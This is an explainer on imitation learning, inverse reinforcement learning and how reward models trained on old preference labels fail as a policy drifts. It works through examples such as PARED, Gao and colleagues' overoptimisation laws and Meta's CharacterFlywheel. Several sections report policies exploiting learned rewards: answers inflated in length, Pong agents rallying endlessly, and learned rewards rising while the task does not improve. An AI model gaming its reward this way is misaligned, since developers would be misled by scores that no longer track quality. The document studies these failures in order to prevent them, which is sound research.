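Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, introduced a method, known as GAIL, that doesn't need a list of features. It trains a neural network, the discriminator, to tell the expert's behaviour from the policy's, and it trains the policy to make the two indistinguishable. Let D be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a sample came from the expert. (Some papers swap the labels.) The discriminator maximises

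average of log D over the expert's samples + average of log(1 − D) over the policy's samples

and the policy earns more when D is high on its own samples.

For any action, the best possible discriminator sets D to the expert's frequency divided by the sum of the expert's and the policy's frequencies. If a manoeuvre makes up 30% of the expert's actions and 10% of the policy's, D is 0.75. It falls to 0.5 when the policy also reaches 30%, and to 0.33 if the policy overshoots to 60%. The reward for a manoeuvre therefore depends on how often the policy already does it.

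Many earlier methods were slow because they had to solve a complete reinforcement learning problem after every change to the reward. GAIL instead alternates between small updates to a discriminator and to the policy. According to the survey *Imitation Learning* (2021), it samples runs from the policy, adjusts the discriminator by one gradient step, and then updates the policy with a reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps each change small, adding a bonus for staying random. Another survey, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), explains that if training succeeds, the discriminator eventually outputs 0.5 for every input.

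A discriminator would immediately distinguish the policy that mixes 0 and 4 paragraphs from the expert, because the expert never writes either number. But it may not help much in correcting the policy. If the policy never writes 2 paragraphs, all its answers look equally unlike the expert's, so the reward doesn't indicate how the policy should change. This is a good reason to start from a policy already trained with behaviour cloning.

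### How much error can remain?

*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) puts many imitation methods into a single framework. A moment is the average of some function over a policy's behaviour, such as its average speed or its average number of paragraphs. The framework treats imitation as a game in which the discriminator picks out a moment on which the policy and expert differ, and the policy is trained to remove the difference. As *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) summarises the result, an approximate solution to this game limits how much worse the policy can be than the expert.

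For methods that match moments of the reward, such as GAIL, the reasoning is short. Suppose that no function available to the discriminator differs between expert and policy by more than ε per step on average. If the true reward is one of these functions, it can't differ by more than ε either. Over T steps, this gives

expert's expected reward − learner's expected reward ≤ εT

With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the learner loses at most 1 unit of reward. This limit grows in proportion to T, while behaviour cloning's worst case grows with T². The improvement comes from measuring ε in the situations the policy itself reaches, so ε already includes any damage from compounding mistakes. This may also make a low ε much harder to achieve than a low error rate on recorded demonstrations.

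Swamy and colleagues also analyse methods that match action values. An action's value is the total reward expected after taking it, which can be as large as the reward of the whole remaining run. A mismatch can therefore do more harm, depending on what they call moment recoverability. Moment recoverability plays much the same role as u in DAgger's bound, which is the damage that one wrong action can do before the expert recovers.

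The bound for reward moments depends on the discriminator having a rich enough set of functions. If the closest available function differs from the true reward by up to δ, the bound rises by 2δT. In the paragraph example with only the feature x, the closest function to 4x − x² is the constant 2, which is off by at most 2. For a single answer (T = 1) and ε = 0, the bound is then 4, which equals the loss of the policy that mixes 0 and 4 paragraphs.

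But a larger set of functions needs more demonstrations. A very flexible network can memorise the demonstrations or fit accidental details in them, and then penalise the policy for harmless differences. Hand-picked features are less prone to this. Ziebart and colleagues note that the error from limited demonstrations grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

The loop also needs trial runs in every round, either in the real world or in a simulator. Ziebart and colleagues' method also assumes that the probabilities of moving from one state to another are known, but Osa and colleagues point out that they often aren't in robotics. Trials are easier to run with language models because each trial is just generated text. Zeng and colleagues observe that the environment is also deterministic, since choosing a token just adds it to the text.

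Even with unlimited trials, the alternating updates may never converge, as the table of rounds shows, and the bound applies only once the game is close to solved. The demonstrations also have to cover the right prompts. Fresh samples can track the policy's new answers to old prompts, but they don't show how the expert would have answered a new kind of prompt.

### What happens when the reward stops changing

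The demonstrations stop influencing the reward if the loop runs only once and the reward function is then used as an ordinary reward model. In the paragraph example, the weight after one round is +1.5. A policy that maximises this fixed reward writes 4 paragraphs, which score 6 but have a true value of 0. The positive weight correctly favours adding paragraphs to an answer with 0 or 1, but it doesn't indicate when to stop. Comparing the 4-paragraph answers with the demonstrations and refitting the reward would have provided that information.

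Waiting until the end of training doesn't solve this, because the final discriminator ideally gives 0.5 to everything the expert and the policy do, so it can't be used to choose between them. The rewards from earlier in training are corrections for particular versions of the policy.

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) directly tests the effect of freezing the discriminator. Its method, PARED, describes each answer by eight features: helpfulness and harmlessness scores from another model, five topic proportions, and length. The discriminator is a logistic model that uses these features, their squares and their products. In the main experiment, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model learned from 4,000 demonstrations to answer adults and children differently. After supervised fine-tuning on these demonstrations, the model went through reinforcement learning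 with a discriminator that was either frozen or repeatedly refitted.

| Result | Frozen | Refitted |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of answers, in tokens (demonstrations: 532) | 1,480 | about 648 |
| Chance that an expert answer outscores a policy answer | 7.6% | about 54% |
| Win rate against the original model | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Win rate when length is not among the features | 83.7% | 84.6% |

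The fine-tuned model had a win rate of 79.0% before any reinforcement learning, so training on the frozen reward made it considerably worse. The average answer grew from 574 tokens to 1,480. By the end, the frozen reward scored the policy's answers higher than the expert's in about 92% of comparisons, so an engineer who watched only the score would have concluded that the model had overtaken the expert.

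Because the features have names, Wiliński and colleagues could find the cause in the reward's coefficients. Length and its square both had positive weights, so the reward for extra length kept increasing. The squared term could have represented an ideal length, as x² does in the paragraph example. Presumably the initial samples included too few overlong answers to show where the ideal was.

Freezing did little harm when the features did not include length. It also did less harm when reinforcement learning started from the original model, with win rates of 67.0% frozen and 72.1% refitted. How much refitting matters therefore depends on whether the policy can find something to exploit. Leaving out length worked about as well as refitting, but it required first identifying length as the problem.

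### How well does the loop work for language models?

In the same experiment, PARED did slightly better than a form of direct preference training that treated the demonstrations as preferred answers and the model's own answers as rejected ones. That method reached 82.0%, and its margin of error overlaps PARED's. Maximising the helpfulness and harmlessness scores directly, without any comparison to the demonstrations, reached only 73.8%. On a Gemma model, however, direct maximisation did better than PARED, with 75.9% against 61.8%.

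There is less evidence that PARED brings the policy closer to the expert. For Qwen models that skipped supervised fine-tuning, the distance between the policy's features and the expert's fell by 69% on one dataset and 78% on another, but for Gemma it fell by only 10%. For models that started from supervised fine-tuning, which had the best win rate in the main experiment, the distance increased. The demonstrations came from GPT-5.1 instead of people, and a single language model judged the answers, so part of the measured gain may come from a style that this judge scores highly.

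*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) used the loop to teach models to reason. The demonstrations were questions with expert answers, without the reasoning behind them. The policy reasoned and then answered, and a critic, the same language model in a second role, tried to pick out the expert's answers. The formula for updating the reward has the same structure as the 2008 one, with a term for the expert's answers minus a term for the policy's.

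At first the critic classified one answer at a time as coming from either the demonstrations or the policy. As the policy improved, the critic's accuracy fell to little better than chance, and the noisy rewards made training unstable. Cai and colleagues then gave the critic both answers to the same question and let it label them a tie, which earned the policy and the critic a partial reward each. They also kept training the critic on all the earlier answers so that it could still recognise old mistakes.

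The experiments compared RARO with other methods that don't need a program to check the answers, including supervised fine-tuning and three rounds of direct preference training. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines four integers to make 24, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with RARO beat the best of these alternatives by 13.7 percentage points and came close to reinforcement learning with an answer checker. A 7-billion-parameter model gained 8.2 points on harder mathematics and 19.1 points in its win rate against expert poems, with GPT-5 as the judge. The mathematical results are more convincing because they don't depend on GPT-5's judgments.

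*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) reports more mixed results. Its method, R-AIRL, scores the reasoning itself. A critic could easily learn to recognise the expert's writing style, so Fanconi and colleagues changed the examples it learns to tell apart. The good examples are the expert's reasoning and any policy reasoning that reaches the expert's answer. The bad examples are policy reasoning that reaches a different answer and expert reasoning with errors deliberately added. This still requires no new human labels, but it relies on checking the policy's answer against the expert's, which wouldn't work for tasks like writing poems, where there is no single correct answer.

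R-AIRL can score the reasoning only at the end, at every fifteenth token, or at every token. The table shows the percentage of test questions each model answered correctly after supervised fine-tuning and after training with the best of these three versions.

| Model | GSM8K (school maths) | MMLU-Pro (mostly science) | MedReason (medicine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 → 85.8 | 48.1 → 50.6 | 65.4 → 67.1 |
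| Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 → 80.6 | 47.2 → 43.3 | 79.5 → 77.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.6 → 90.4 | 53.9 → 55.6 | 67.4 → 69.2 |

R-AIRL scored higher in seven of the nine cases, but only the three gains on GSM8K are large. The other four are between 1.7 and 2.5 points, and each score has a margin of error of about 2 points. Picking the best of three versions also makes R-AIRL look somewhat better than it is. GSM8K is also the only dataset of the three whose demonstrations came from humans.

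Fanconi and colleagues also found cases in which the learned reward rose but the model didn't get better at the task, even though the critic was still being updated. They call this reward–task decoupling and show it for Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU-Pro. When the critic can no longer tell the policy's outputs from the expert's, the policy may have matched the expert, as it should have in theory, or it may just have learned to exploit a weak critic. Only a separate test of the task can show which has happened.

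The problem was more common when the critic scored every token, which Fanconi and colleagues blame on the critic's many small errors feeding into the reward. Trained this way, Qwen2.5-7B got only 38.4% on GSM8K, compared with 70.1% from supervised fine-tuning. But the same reward was still useful for choosing among finished answers. Using it to pick the best of 16 attempts by that badly trained model raised accuracy to 55.7%. Selection is limited to answers the model can already write, so the reward's errors could do much less damage than they did in training.

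## Why do these remedies not carry over to preference labels?

The methods above all rely on the expert. DAgger collects new labels from the expert, ALICE reweights what the expert did, and inverse reinforcement learning compares each new batch of the learner's samples with the same expert recordings. They assume that the expert's behaviour is good, so nobody has to judge whether it beats the learner's latest attempt. Preference labels don't allow that assumption about the outputs they compare, so somebody has to judge the policy's new outputs.

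### What a label leaves open

Both outputs in a labelled pair stay fixed after the person judges them. Suppose a label in the paragraph example records that an answer with 1 paragraph beat an answer with none, and the policy now writes 2 paragraphs. A program could copy inverse reinforcement learning by keeping the old winner and replacing the loser with the new answer. The new label would usually be false, because the new answer is worth 4 and the old winner is worth 3. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a human would choose the old winner only 27% of the time.

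The substitution fails because the winner of a comparison needn't be good. The expert always writes 2 paragraphs, so a learner that writes too many can go back to 2. The old labels only favour 1 paragraph over none. They don't identify the right number, and a policy that aimed for 1 would stop too early.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, explain the difference by asking what the human was choosing from. In a comparison, the options are the two outputs on display. In a demonstration, they are all the things the expert could have done. If the human always picks the best option, a label gives a single inequality, r(winner) ≥ r(loser), while a demonstration gives one for every alternative. For a human who sometimes errs, the probability of choosing option c is

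P(c) = exp(k × r(c)) / (sum of exp(k × r) over all the options)

where a higher k means a more reliable human. With two options and k = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

A demonstration is a choice from a wider set of options than a preference label, which helps reveal a reward function that is too simple. If the reward is w times the number of paragraphs, no value of w makes the expert's 2 paragraphs the unique best choice, so one demonstration shows that the function is missing something. A label that prefers 1 paragraph to none fits any positive w, so it doesn't reveal the problem.

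This extra information in demonstrations comes from an assumption about what else the expert could have done, and that assumption may be wrong. Nobody observes the expert's options, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot that guesses them wrongly may infer the wrong reward. For example, if an expert stopped at 2 paragraphs because of a deadline, the demonstration doesn't show that they preferred 2 paragraphs to 3. In a comparison, the options are known.

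Preference labels also leave the reward model's scores partly undetermined. They never fix the zero point, and they leave even more open when the comparisons fall into separate groups. Suppose people compare answers of zero paragraphs with answers of one, and answers of three with answers of four, but never compare across the two pairs. Suppose also that the reward model keeps a separate score for each length, and the labels imply that one paragraph scores 3 points higher than zero, and three paragraphs 3 points higher than four. The labels don't determine whether three paragraphs are better than one, because adding 100 points to the scores of both longer lengths fits them equally well. A policy trained on these scores might switch to long answers without any evidence that people prefer them to short ones.

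### A reward fitted to short answers

Real reward models fit a pattern to the labelled answers and extend it to others, rather than storing a separate score for each one. Suppose the reward model is a straight line, r(x) = wx, where x is the number of paragraphs in an answer. People label a very large number of pairs, each with one answer of 0 paragraphs and one of 1. The true values of these answers are 0 and 3, so people prefer the longer one in sigmoid(3) = 95% of pairs. The model gives the longer answer a sigmoid(w) probability of being preferred, so training sets w to 3. The model then matches exactly how often people choose each answer in these pairs.

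Reinforcement learning favours longer answers, so the policy starts writing 3 or 4 paragraphs. The line gives these scores of 9 and 12, so the model still predicts that people will prefer the longer answer 95% of the time. Their true values are 3 and 0, so people would choose the longer one only 5% of the time. Every old label is still true, since 1 paragraph is better than none, and an engineer who tested the reward model on new pairs of answers with 0 and 1 paragraphs would find nothing wrong with it.

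### Why more labels of the same kind don't help

The fitted line depends on which comparisons are used. For each set of comparisons, the table shows the best-fitting slope with unlimited labels and what the model predicts about answers of 3 and 4 paragraphs.

| Lengths that people compared | Best slope | Predicted chance that 4 beats 3 | True chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 3 | 95% | 5% |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 73% | 5% |
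| 2 and 3 | −1 | 27% | 5% |
| 3 and 4 | −3 | 5% | 5% |
| All pairs of lengths, equally often | 0 | 50% | 5% |

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that Bradley–Terry training minimises the average KL divergence between the true and predicted choice probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often people compared it. A reward model that can't be right everywhere will therefore be most accurate where the old policy's answers were most common.

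This is the covariate shift under misspecification that Ackermann and colleagues describe. As labels accumulate, the reward model's loss on the old policy's responses approaches the lowest this type of model can reach. With n labels, part of their bound on the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so a hundred times as many labels reduce that part to a tenth. But the reward model is converging on the best fit for the old responses, which has a slope of 3 in the example.

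Statisticians call an estimate inconsistent if it misses its target even with unlimited data. Ackermann and colleagues show that, from the first policy update onwards, the usual reward model is generally an inconsistent estimate of the best one for the current policy. The direction in which training moves the policy is generally inconsistent too, because the algorithm calculates it from the reward model's scores. In the example, the old line still gives longer answers higher scores when the policy should be writing shorter ones. Its average loss on pairs of 3 and 4 is 2.91, compared with 0.19 for the best line and 0.69 for giving each answer a 50% chance, so the old line does much worse than guessing.

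Their proof doesn't show how far the old fit will fall behind the best new one, which depends on how badly the model is misspecified and how far the policy has moved. To illustrate the problem, Ackermann and colleagues trained a policy to pick points on a plane where the true reward has many peaks and valleys. The reward model, a network with only four hidden units, was accurate near the starting policy's points but soon became unreliable as the policy moved. The policy's true reward rose and then fell. A reward model with billions of parameters can fit human judgement much more closely, so misspecification may do far less harm.

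A bigger network doesn't help if no set of scores could reproduce people's choices. Pukdee and colleagues tested this with artificial preferences among 16 items. In one version, a set of scores explained the preferences exactly. In the other, they altered the preferences so that no scores could, while keeping the best-fitting scores the same. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points in the first version, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 in the second. The learned scores came close to the best-fitting ones in both. The experiment had no policy drift, so it measures only the error that remains when the model has the wrong form.

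### When old labels are enough

Suppose instead that the reward model has a squared term, r(x) = ax + bx², so it can represent the true reward, which has a = 4 and b = −1. Labels on 0 and 1 imply only that a + b = 3. The true reward satisfies this, but so do the straight line with a = 3 and b = 0 and the curve with a = 2 and b = 1, which rises ever faster with length. These three can't be distinguished even with unlimited labels of this kind, so having the right type of model isn't sufficient.

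Now suppose some of the labels compare answers of length 1 and length 2. People prefer the longer answer 73% of the time, so a + 3b = 1. Together with the earlier equation, this gives a = 4 and b = −1. The model then correctly predicts that people usually prefer length 3 to length 4, although nobody has judged an answer of either length.

Pukdee and colleagues prove a general version of this. If some scores explain people's choices exactly, and the reward model can represent those scores, then with unlimited labels Bradley–Terry training recovers the true probability for every pair that people compare. It makes no difference how often each pair comes up. Predictions about other outputs depend on a quantity that they call connectivity:

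λ = the lowest possible value of (average squared disagreement on the compared pairs) / (variance of the disagreement on the outputs of interest)

Here the ratio compares disagreements between two candidate reward models, and λ is its lowest value for any two candidates. The numerator is their disagreement about how much better one output in a pair is than the other. If two candidates agree about every labelled pair but differ on the new policy's answers, λ is 0 and the labels can't be used to choose between them. If λ is above 0, the error shrinks as labels accumulate, and its upper limit is proportional to 1/λ.

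The remaining difficulty is that few of the old labels may be relevant. In the example, the model's prediction for 4 against 3 is

r(4) − r(3) = 3 × [r(2) − r(1)] − 2 × [r(1) − r(0)]

so an error in comparing 2 with 1 counts three times. Suppose that only 50 of 5,000 labels compare these two lengths. The predicted difference is then −3 on average, with a standard error of about 1. Halving that error would take 20,000 labels in the same proportions, but 150 extra comparisons of 1 with 2 would do nearly as well.

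Real datasets show a similar pattern, though less neatly. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models, each on 10,000 pairs from one of four public datasets, and tested them all on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions. The model trained on UltraFeedback ranked 82.2% of the test pairs correctly. The models trained on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which emphasise safety and had the lowest connectivity to the test set, ranked 74.0% and 74.8% correctly. The model trained on SHP ranked 78.4% correctly, even though SHP had higher connectivity to the test set than UltraFeedback's own training data. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to the larger score differences that the model learned from UltraFeedback. The test labels came from another reward model, so differences in what each dataset's labellers valued may also explain part of the gap.

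### Low average error and high regret

Developers usually judge a reward model by its average accuracy on held-out labels, but they care about the policy it produces. A policy's regret is the true value it gives up compared with the best policy available. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) examines reward models whose error has a known bound. According to Ackermann and colleagues, it shows that a reward model with a small training error can still lead to a policy with large regret under distribution shift.

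One serious error on answers that are rare in the training data is enough to cause high regret, provided the policy can produce those answers. Suppose that half of the old policy's answers have 2 paragraphs and 1 in 1,000 has 4. The reward model gives every length its true value except 4 paragraphs, which it scores as 5 instead of 0. Its average error on the old answers is only 0.005. But 5 is now the highest score, so a policy that maximises the score will always write 4 paragraphs. These answers have a true value of 0, and the regret is 4, the largest possible in this example.

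A KL penalty may not prevent this. Going from 1 in 1,000 to every time gives a KL divergence of log(1,000), or about 6.9. With β = 0.05, the default in Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, the penalty is 0.35, which leaves a net reward of 4.65. Always writing 2 paragraphs would earn 3.97 after its smaller penalty. In this example, 2 paragraphs would be the better choice only if β were above about 0.16.

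Low average error does guarantee low regret if it is low enough relative to the probability of the rarest response. When a response makes up a share p of the training distribution, an average error of ε allows an error of ε/p on that response. In the example, an average error below 0.004 would have ruled out the bad policy, because 4 paragraphs could not then have scored more than 4. Language models have far rarer outputs. If each token of a 100-token answer has a probability of 50%, the whole answer has a probability of about 1 in 10^30, so no realistic training error is small enough to rule out a serious mistake about it. Such mistakes needn't be common, because reward models generalise between similar answers.

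Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured how well a reward model's accuracy predicts regret. They trained ten reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels flipped, then used each in turn as the gold reward model for the others. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and its policy's performance was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of n answers, and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty. Reward models of similar accuracy could produce policies with quite different regret. These results are evidence that accuracy is a weak guide in general, but they don't measure how much harm policy drift does, because the errors came from flipped labels.

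When Wen and colleagues took the test answers from the model they went on to optimise, the correlation rose slightly for PPO, to 0.65, but fell to 0.64 for best-of-n. These answers came from the model before training and don't show what the optimised policy would write, so the result doesn't count against the importance of on-policy data. The quality of the answers mattered more than their source. For PPO, accuracy predicted regret best on pairs in which a very good answer beat an average one. Wen and colleagues suggest that this is because PPO moves the policy towards highly ranked answers, where errors then do the most harm.

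### Would a model of pairwise preference do better?

A reward model scores one answer at a time. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) propose a preference model that reads two answers and predicts the probability that a human prefers the first. They then train a policy to write answers that no other policy's answers beat on average. They claim that a preference model depends much less than a reward model does on which policy produced the training data. The right prediction for any pair is the share of people who prefer the first answer, however often the pair appears in the data.

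The claim holds up well when preferences are cyclic. Suppose a third of readers rank three answers in the order A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Each reader is consistent, but two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No scores can reproduce this. If the old policy writes A and B 45% of the time each and C 10%, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores rank A first and give C a 44% chance of beating A. If the policy instead writes C and A 45% of the time each and B 10%, the best-fitting scores rank C first and give it a 62% chance of beating A. The true chance that C beats A is 67% in both cases, and a preference model could learn it from either dataset.

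Munos and colleagues prove that the fitted rewards depend on the sampling policy whenever Bradley–Terry scores can't capture people's preferences. When the scores can capture them, a preference model has much less advantage over a reward model. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) points out that if people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, a model of pairwise margins ideally learns the difference between two rewards, which an ordinary reward model also provides.

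The preferences in the paragraph example do follow the formula, and a preference model still fails there in the same way as the straight line. A model trained only on answers of 0 and 1 can learn that 1 beats 0 in 95% of cases, but the labels don't constrain its prediction for 3 against 4. If it extends the pattern that longer answers win, it makes the same mistake as the line. The theoretical argument of Munos and colleagues covers only pairs that the policies behind the data could have produced, and it assumes unlimited data and a model that can represent any preference. They acknowledge that a real preference model may still depend on how much data it has near each pair, and they use a KL penalty partly for this reason. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) similarly requires the data to determine people's preferences over the relevant pairs when estimating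 win rates, though it doesn't require Bradley–Terry scores.

Preference models could be more useful to developers who keep collecting labels. Suppose they combine the old pairs, in which 1 beats 0, with an equal number of new pairs, in which 3 beats 4. The best straight line has a slope of 0, which predicts neither set of choices. A flexible preference model could learn both, so the old labels would remain useful, as Munos and colleagues argue. But a reward model with a squared term could also learn both. For preferences like these, the advantage comes from having a more flexible model, which doesn't have to look at two answers at once.

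The experiments in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* don't establish how large the advantage is. On a summarisation task, a large language model acting as the judge preferred the best version of the method to a policy trained on a reward model in 60% of comparisons. Munos and colleagues caution that this comparison isn't fair, because the two methods rely on different learned models that may differ in quality. A direct test would be to train a reward model and a preference model of the same size on the same old labels, then check both against human judgements of a later policy's answers.

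## How quickly does a reward model trained on old preference labels become unreliable?

The straight line in the paragraph example becomes inaccurate as soon as the policy writes 3 paragraphs. Real reward models are more flexible, so it takes experiments to find out how long they stay reliable. Researchers have studied this in video games, simulated robots, language models (with a gold reward model scoring the outputs), and a chatbot used by millions of people.

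### Endless rallies in Pong

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* reports an early test. Its method normally collects comparisons of new clips throughout training, at a decreasing rate. For the test, Christiano, Leike and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start. They kept the number of labels the same, at 700 for each simulated robot and 5,500 for each Atari game. A program with access to the true score supplied the labels, so human error can't explain the results.

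The policies trained on early labels did badly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to extremely long rallies. Christiano and colleagues explain that the agent encountered a different mix of situations as it learned, so the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. An untrained Pong player often misses the ball and hardly ever scores, so the early clips presumably contained a lot of information about losing points and very little about winning them.

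This was a very hard test for the reward model because the labelled clips came from a policy that hadn't learned anything yet. Labellers for a language model usually compare responses from a model that can already answer questions. The experiment shows that a reward model trained on old labels can fail badly, but it doesn't show how much the policy can change before that happens.

### The rise and fall of the gold score

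Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured this distance for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as their gold reward model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the winner. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimised a policy against each one without collecting more labels.

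At first the gold score rose along with the learned score. Then it reached a peak and fell, while the learned score kept rising. Gao and colleagues compared the gold score with d, the square root of the KL divergence between the current policy and the starting policy. Two formulas fitted the results:

best-of-n sampling: gold score = d × (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β log d)

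Here α mainly determines how much the policy gains early on, and β determines how strongly the curve bends downwards. The starting policy has a gold score of 0. For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.4, the reinforcement learning formula gives these values:

| KL divergence from the starting policy | 0 | 5 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 148 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold score | 0 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0 |

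Most of the gain comes early, and the policy then loses it over a much longer distance. In general, the curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e (about 2.7) times that distance. Without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. If the gold score peaks after 1,000 steps, the formula implies that the whole gain is gone after about 2,700.

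Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The exact form of the other formula is less well supported. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that it also fits direct preference training, which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, but that a simple quadratic in d fits about equally well.

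Larger reward models stayed reliable for longer. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for reward models of every size, but β was smaller for larger ones. In the example above, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 20 to 106 and raises its height from 1.8 to 3.1. The size of the policy mattered much less. A 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a 1.2-billion-parameter one.

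More labels also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that point, more data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation, though *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* notes that the study found no explicit law for dataset size. Training on the same data four times instead of once made no difference, while four times as much data gave a substantial improvement. In a finite dataset, extra labels reduce random error and include more of the old policy's rare answers, so they can help even if, as argued, more labels of the same kind can't fix a misspecified reward model.

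In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty didn't make the reward model more reliable. At a given KL divergence, policies trained with and without the penalty had about the same gold score, so the penalty acted like stopping training early. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

They also used the formula to estimate how much fresh labels would help. If developers split the same total distance d into k equal stages and train a new reward model before each one, the final gold score rises by βd log k. With β = 0.4 and d = 4.5, two stages would add about 1.2. This gain is calculated rather than measured, and it assumes that α and β stay the same at each stage and that the stage distances sum to the total.

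Random errors in the reward model wouldn't explain the fall in the gold score. If the learned score were the true value plus independent, normally distributed noise, a higher learned score would always mean a higher true value on average, though the true value would rise more slowly. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from the policy's answers becoming unlike the reward model's training data, and that the β term reflects this.

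The gold model stood in for human labellers, but its labels were perfectly consistent, which human labels aren't. The gold model and the reward models were all versions of GPT-3, so they may have shared some errors, which would not show up as overoptimisation. The experiment also leaves out cases where labellers choose an answer that only appears to be what they want. It shows that a reward model can fail through policy drift alone, when the judge never changes, but how far the policy must drift before this happens may be quite different with human labellers.

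### Training a new policy on an old reward

In the cases so far, the reward model failed because the policy moved on from the labelled data. It can also fail on a new policy trained from scratch, even if people kept supplying labels throughout the first policy's training, because by then most of the labels may concern skilled behaviour.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, froze learned rewards and used them to train new policies from scratch. Earlier work on Atari games included a short test of this kind. In one task, a running simulation called HalfCheetah, they varied how much the original policy trained between rounds of labelling, from a total of 1 million steps to 8 million, but kept the number of comparisons the same. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each.

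When the original policy trained for longer, it performed better, but new policies trained from scratch on the resulting reward model performed worse. In one of the 8-million-step runs, nearly all the labelled clips showed behaviour with a high true reward, while the clips from a 1-million-step run covered the range of true rewards much more evenly. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward model from the longer run fitted the good behaviour too closely and gave poor guidance to a policy that was still moving at random. An engineer who checked only the original policy would have picked the reward model that was worst for training a new one.

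In a simpler task, an agent earns reward for staying in one of two connected rooms, so the original policies rarely entered the other room and the data included little from it. A single reward network sometimes scored places there very highly. Some of the new policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many earned close to nothing. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five networks, all the new policies did at least as well as the originals. Averaging probably helped because the networks made different errors, which lowered the highest false scores.

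These are small tasks with simple rewards, and extra practice made no significant difference in the two-room environments. The failure also isn't inevitable. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used human preferences to correct an existing reward function, then trained new policies on the corrected version. These policies did nearly as well as possible in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But performance on the glucose task got worse when training ran for many more steps than the researchers had used while correcting the reward.

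### Meta's chatbot characters

The fullest evidence from a deployed system comes from *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes 15 versions of a Meta language model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After releasing a version, the team sampled recent conversations, had annotators compare answers, and trained a new reward model on the old and new labels together. The team then used this reward model to help train the next version.

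For static pairs, the annotators read an existing conversation and compared possible replies to the last message. For interactive pairs, they chatted with a character themselves and judged its replies turn by turn. Nie and colleagues tested reward models from four dates in late 2024 on the pairs from each date. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each model ranked the same way as the annotators, with static pairs first and interactive second. Guessing would give 50%.

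| Reward model's latest labels | September pairs | October pairs | November pairs | December pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5 / 60.8 | 57.2 / 50.3 | 55.8 / 50.0 | 57.5 / 51.3 |
| October | 71.5 / 63.4 | 72.1 / 64.4 | 55.7 / 51.0 | 55.5 / 52.1 |
| November | 73.2 / 64.5 | 74.3 / 62.4 | 72.5 / 62.8 | 61.9 / 54.6 |
| December | 74.2 / 64.4 | 73.5 / 63.1 | 75.4 / 64.8 | 74.2 / 66.9 |

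The September model lost about two thirds of its advantage over guessing on the next batch of static pairs, dated 25 days later, and almost all of it on interactive pairs. Its accuracy was then about the same in December as in October, so it didn't decay gradually with age. The October model did no better on the November pairs, even though it had just been trained on fresh labels.

The starting figure of 72.5% isn't unusually low. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten language models on a fixed public dataset of human preferences, and none reached a ROC-AUC of 0.74 without extra features. ROC-AUC also runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1, but it isn't the same as accuracy. Disagreement among people limits how accurately any model can predict their labels. In a separate test by Nie and colleagues, a reward model agreed with 60% of labels from a single annotator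 and 71% of those on which three annotators agreed. Accuracy of 57% on a new batch may therefore understate how well the September model still predicted people's preferences.

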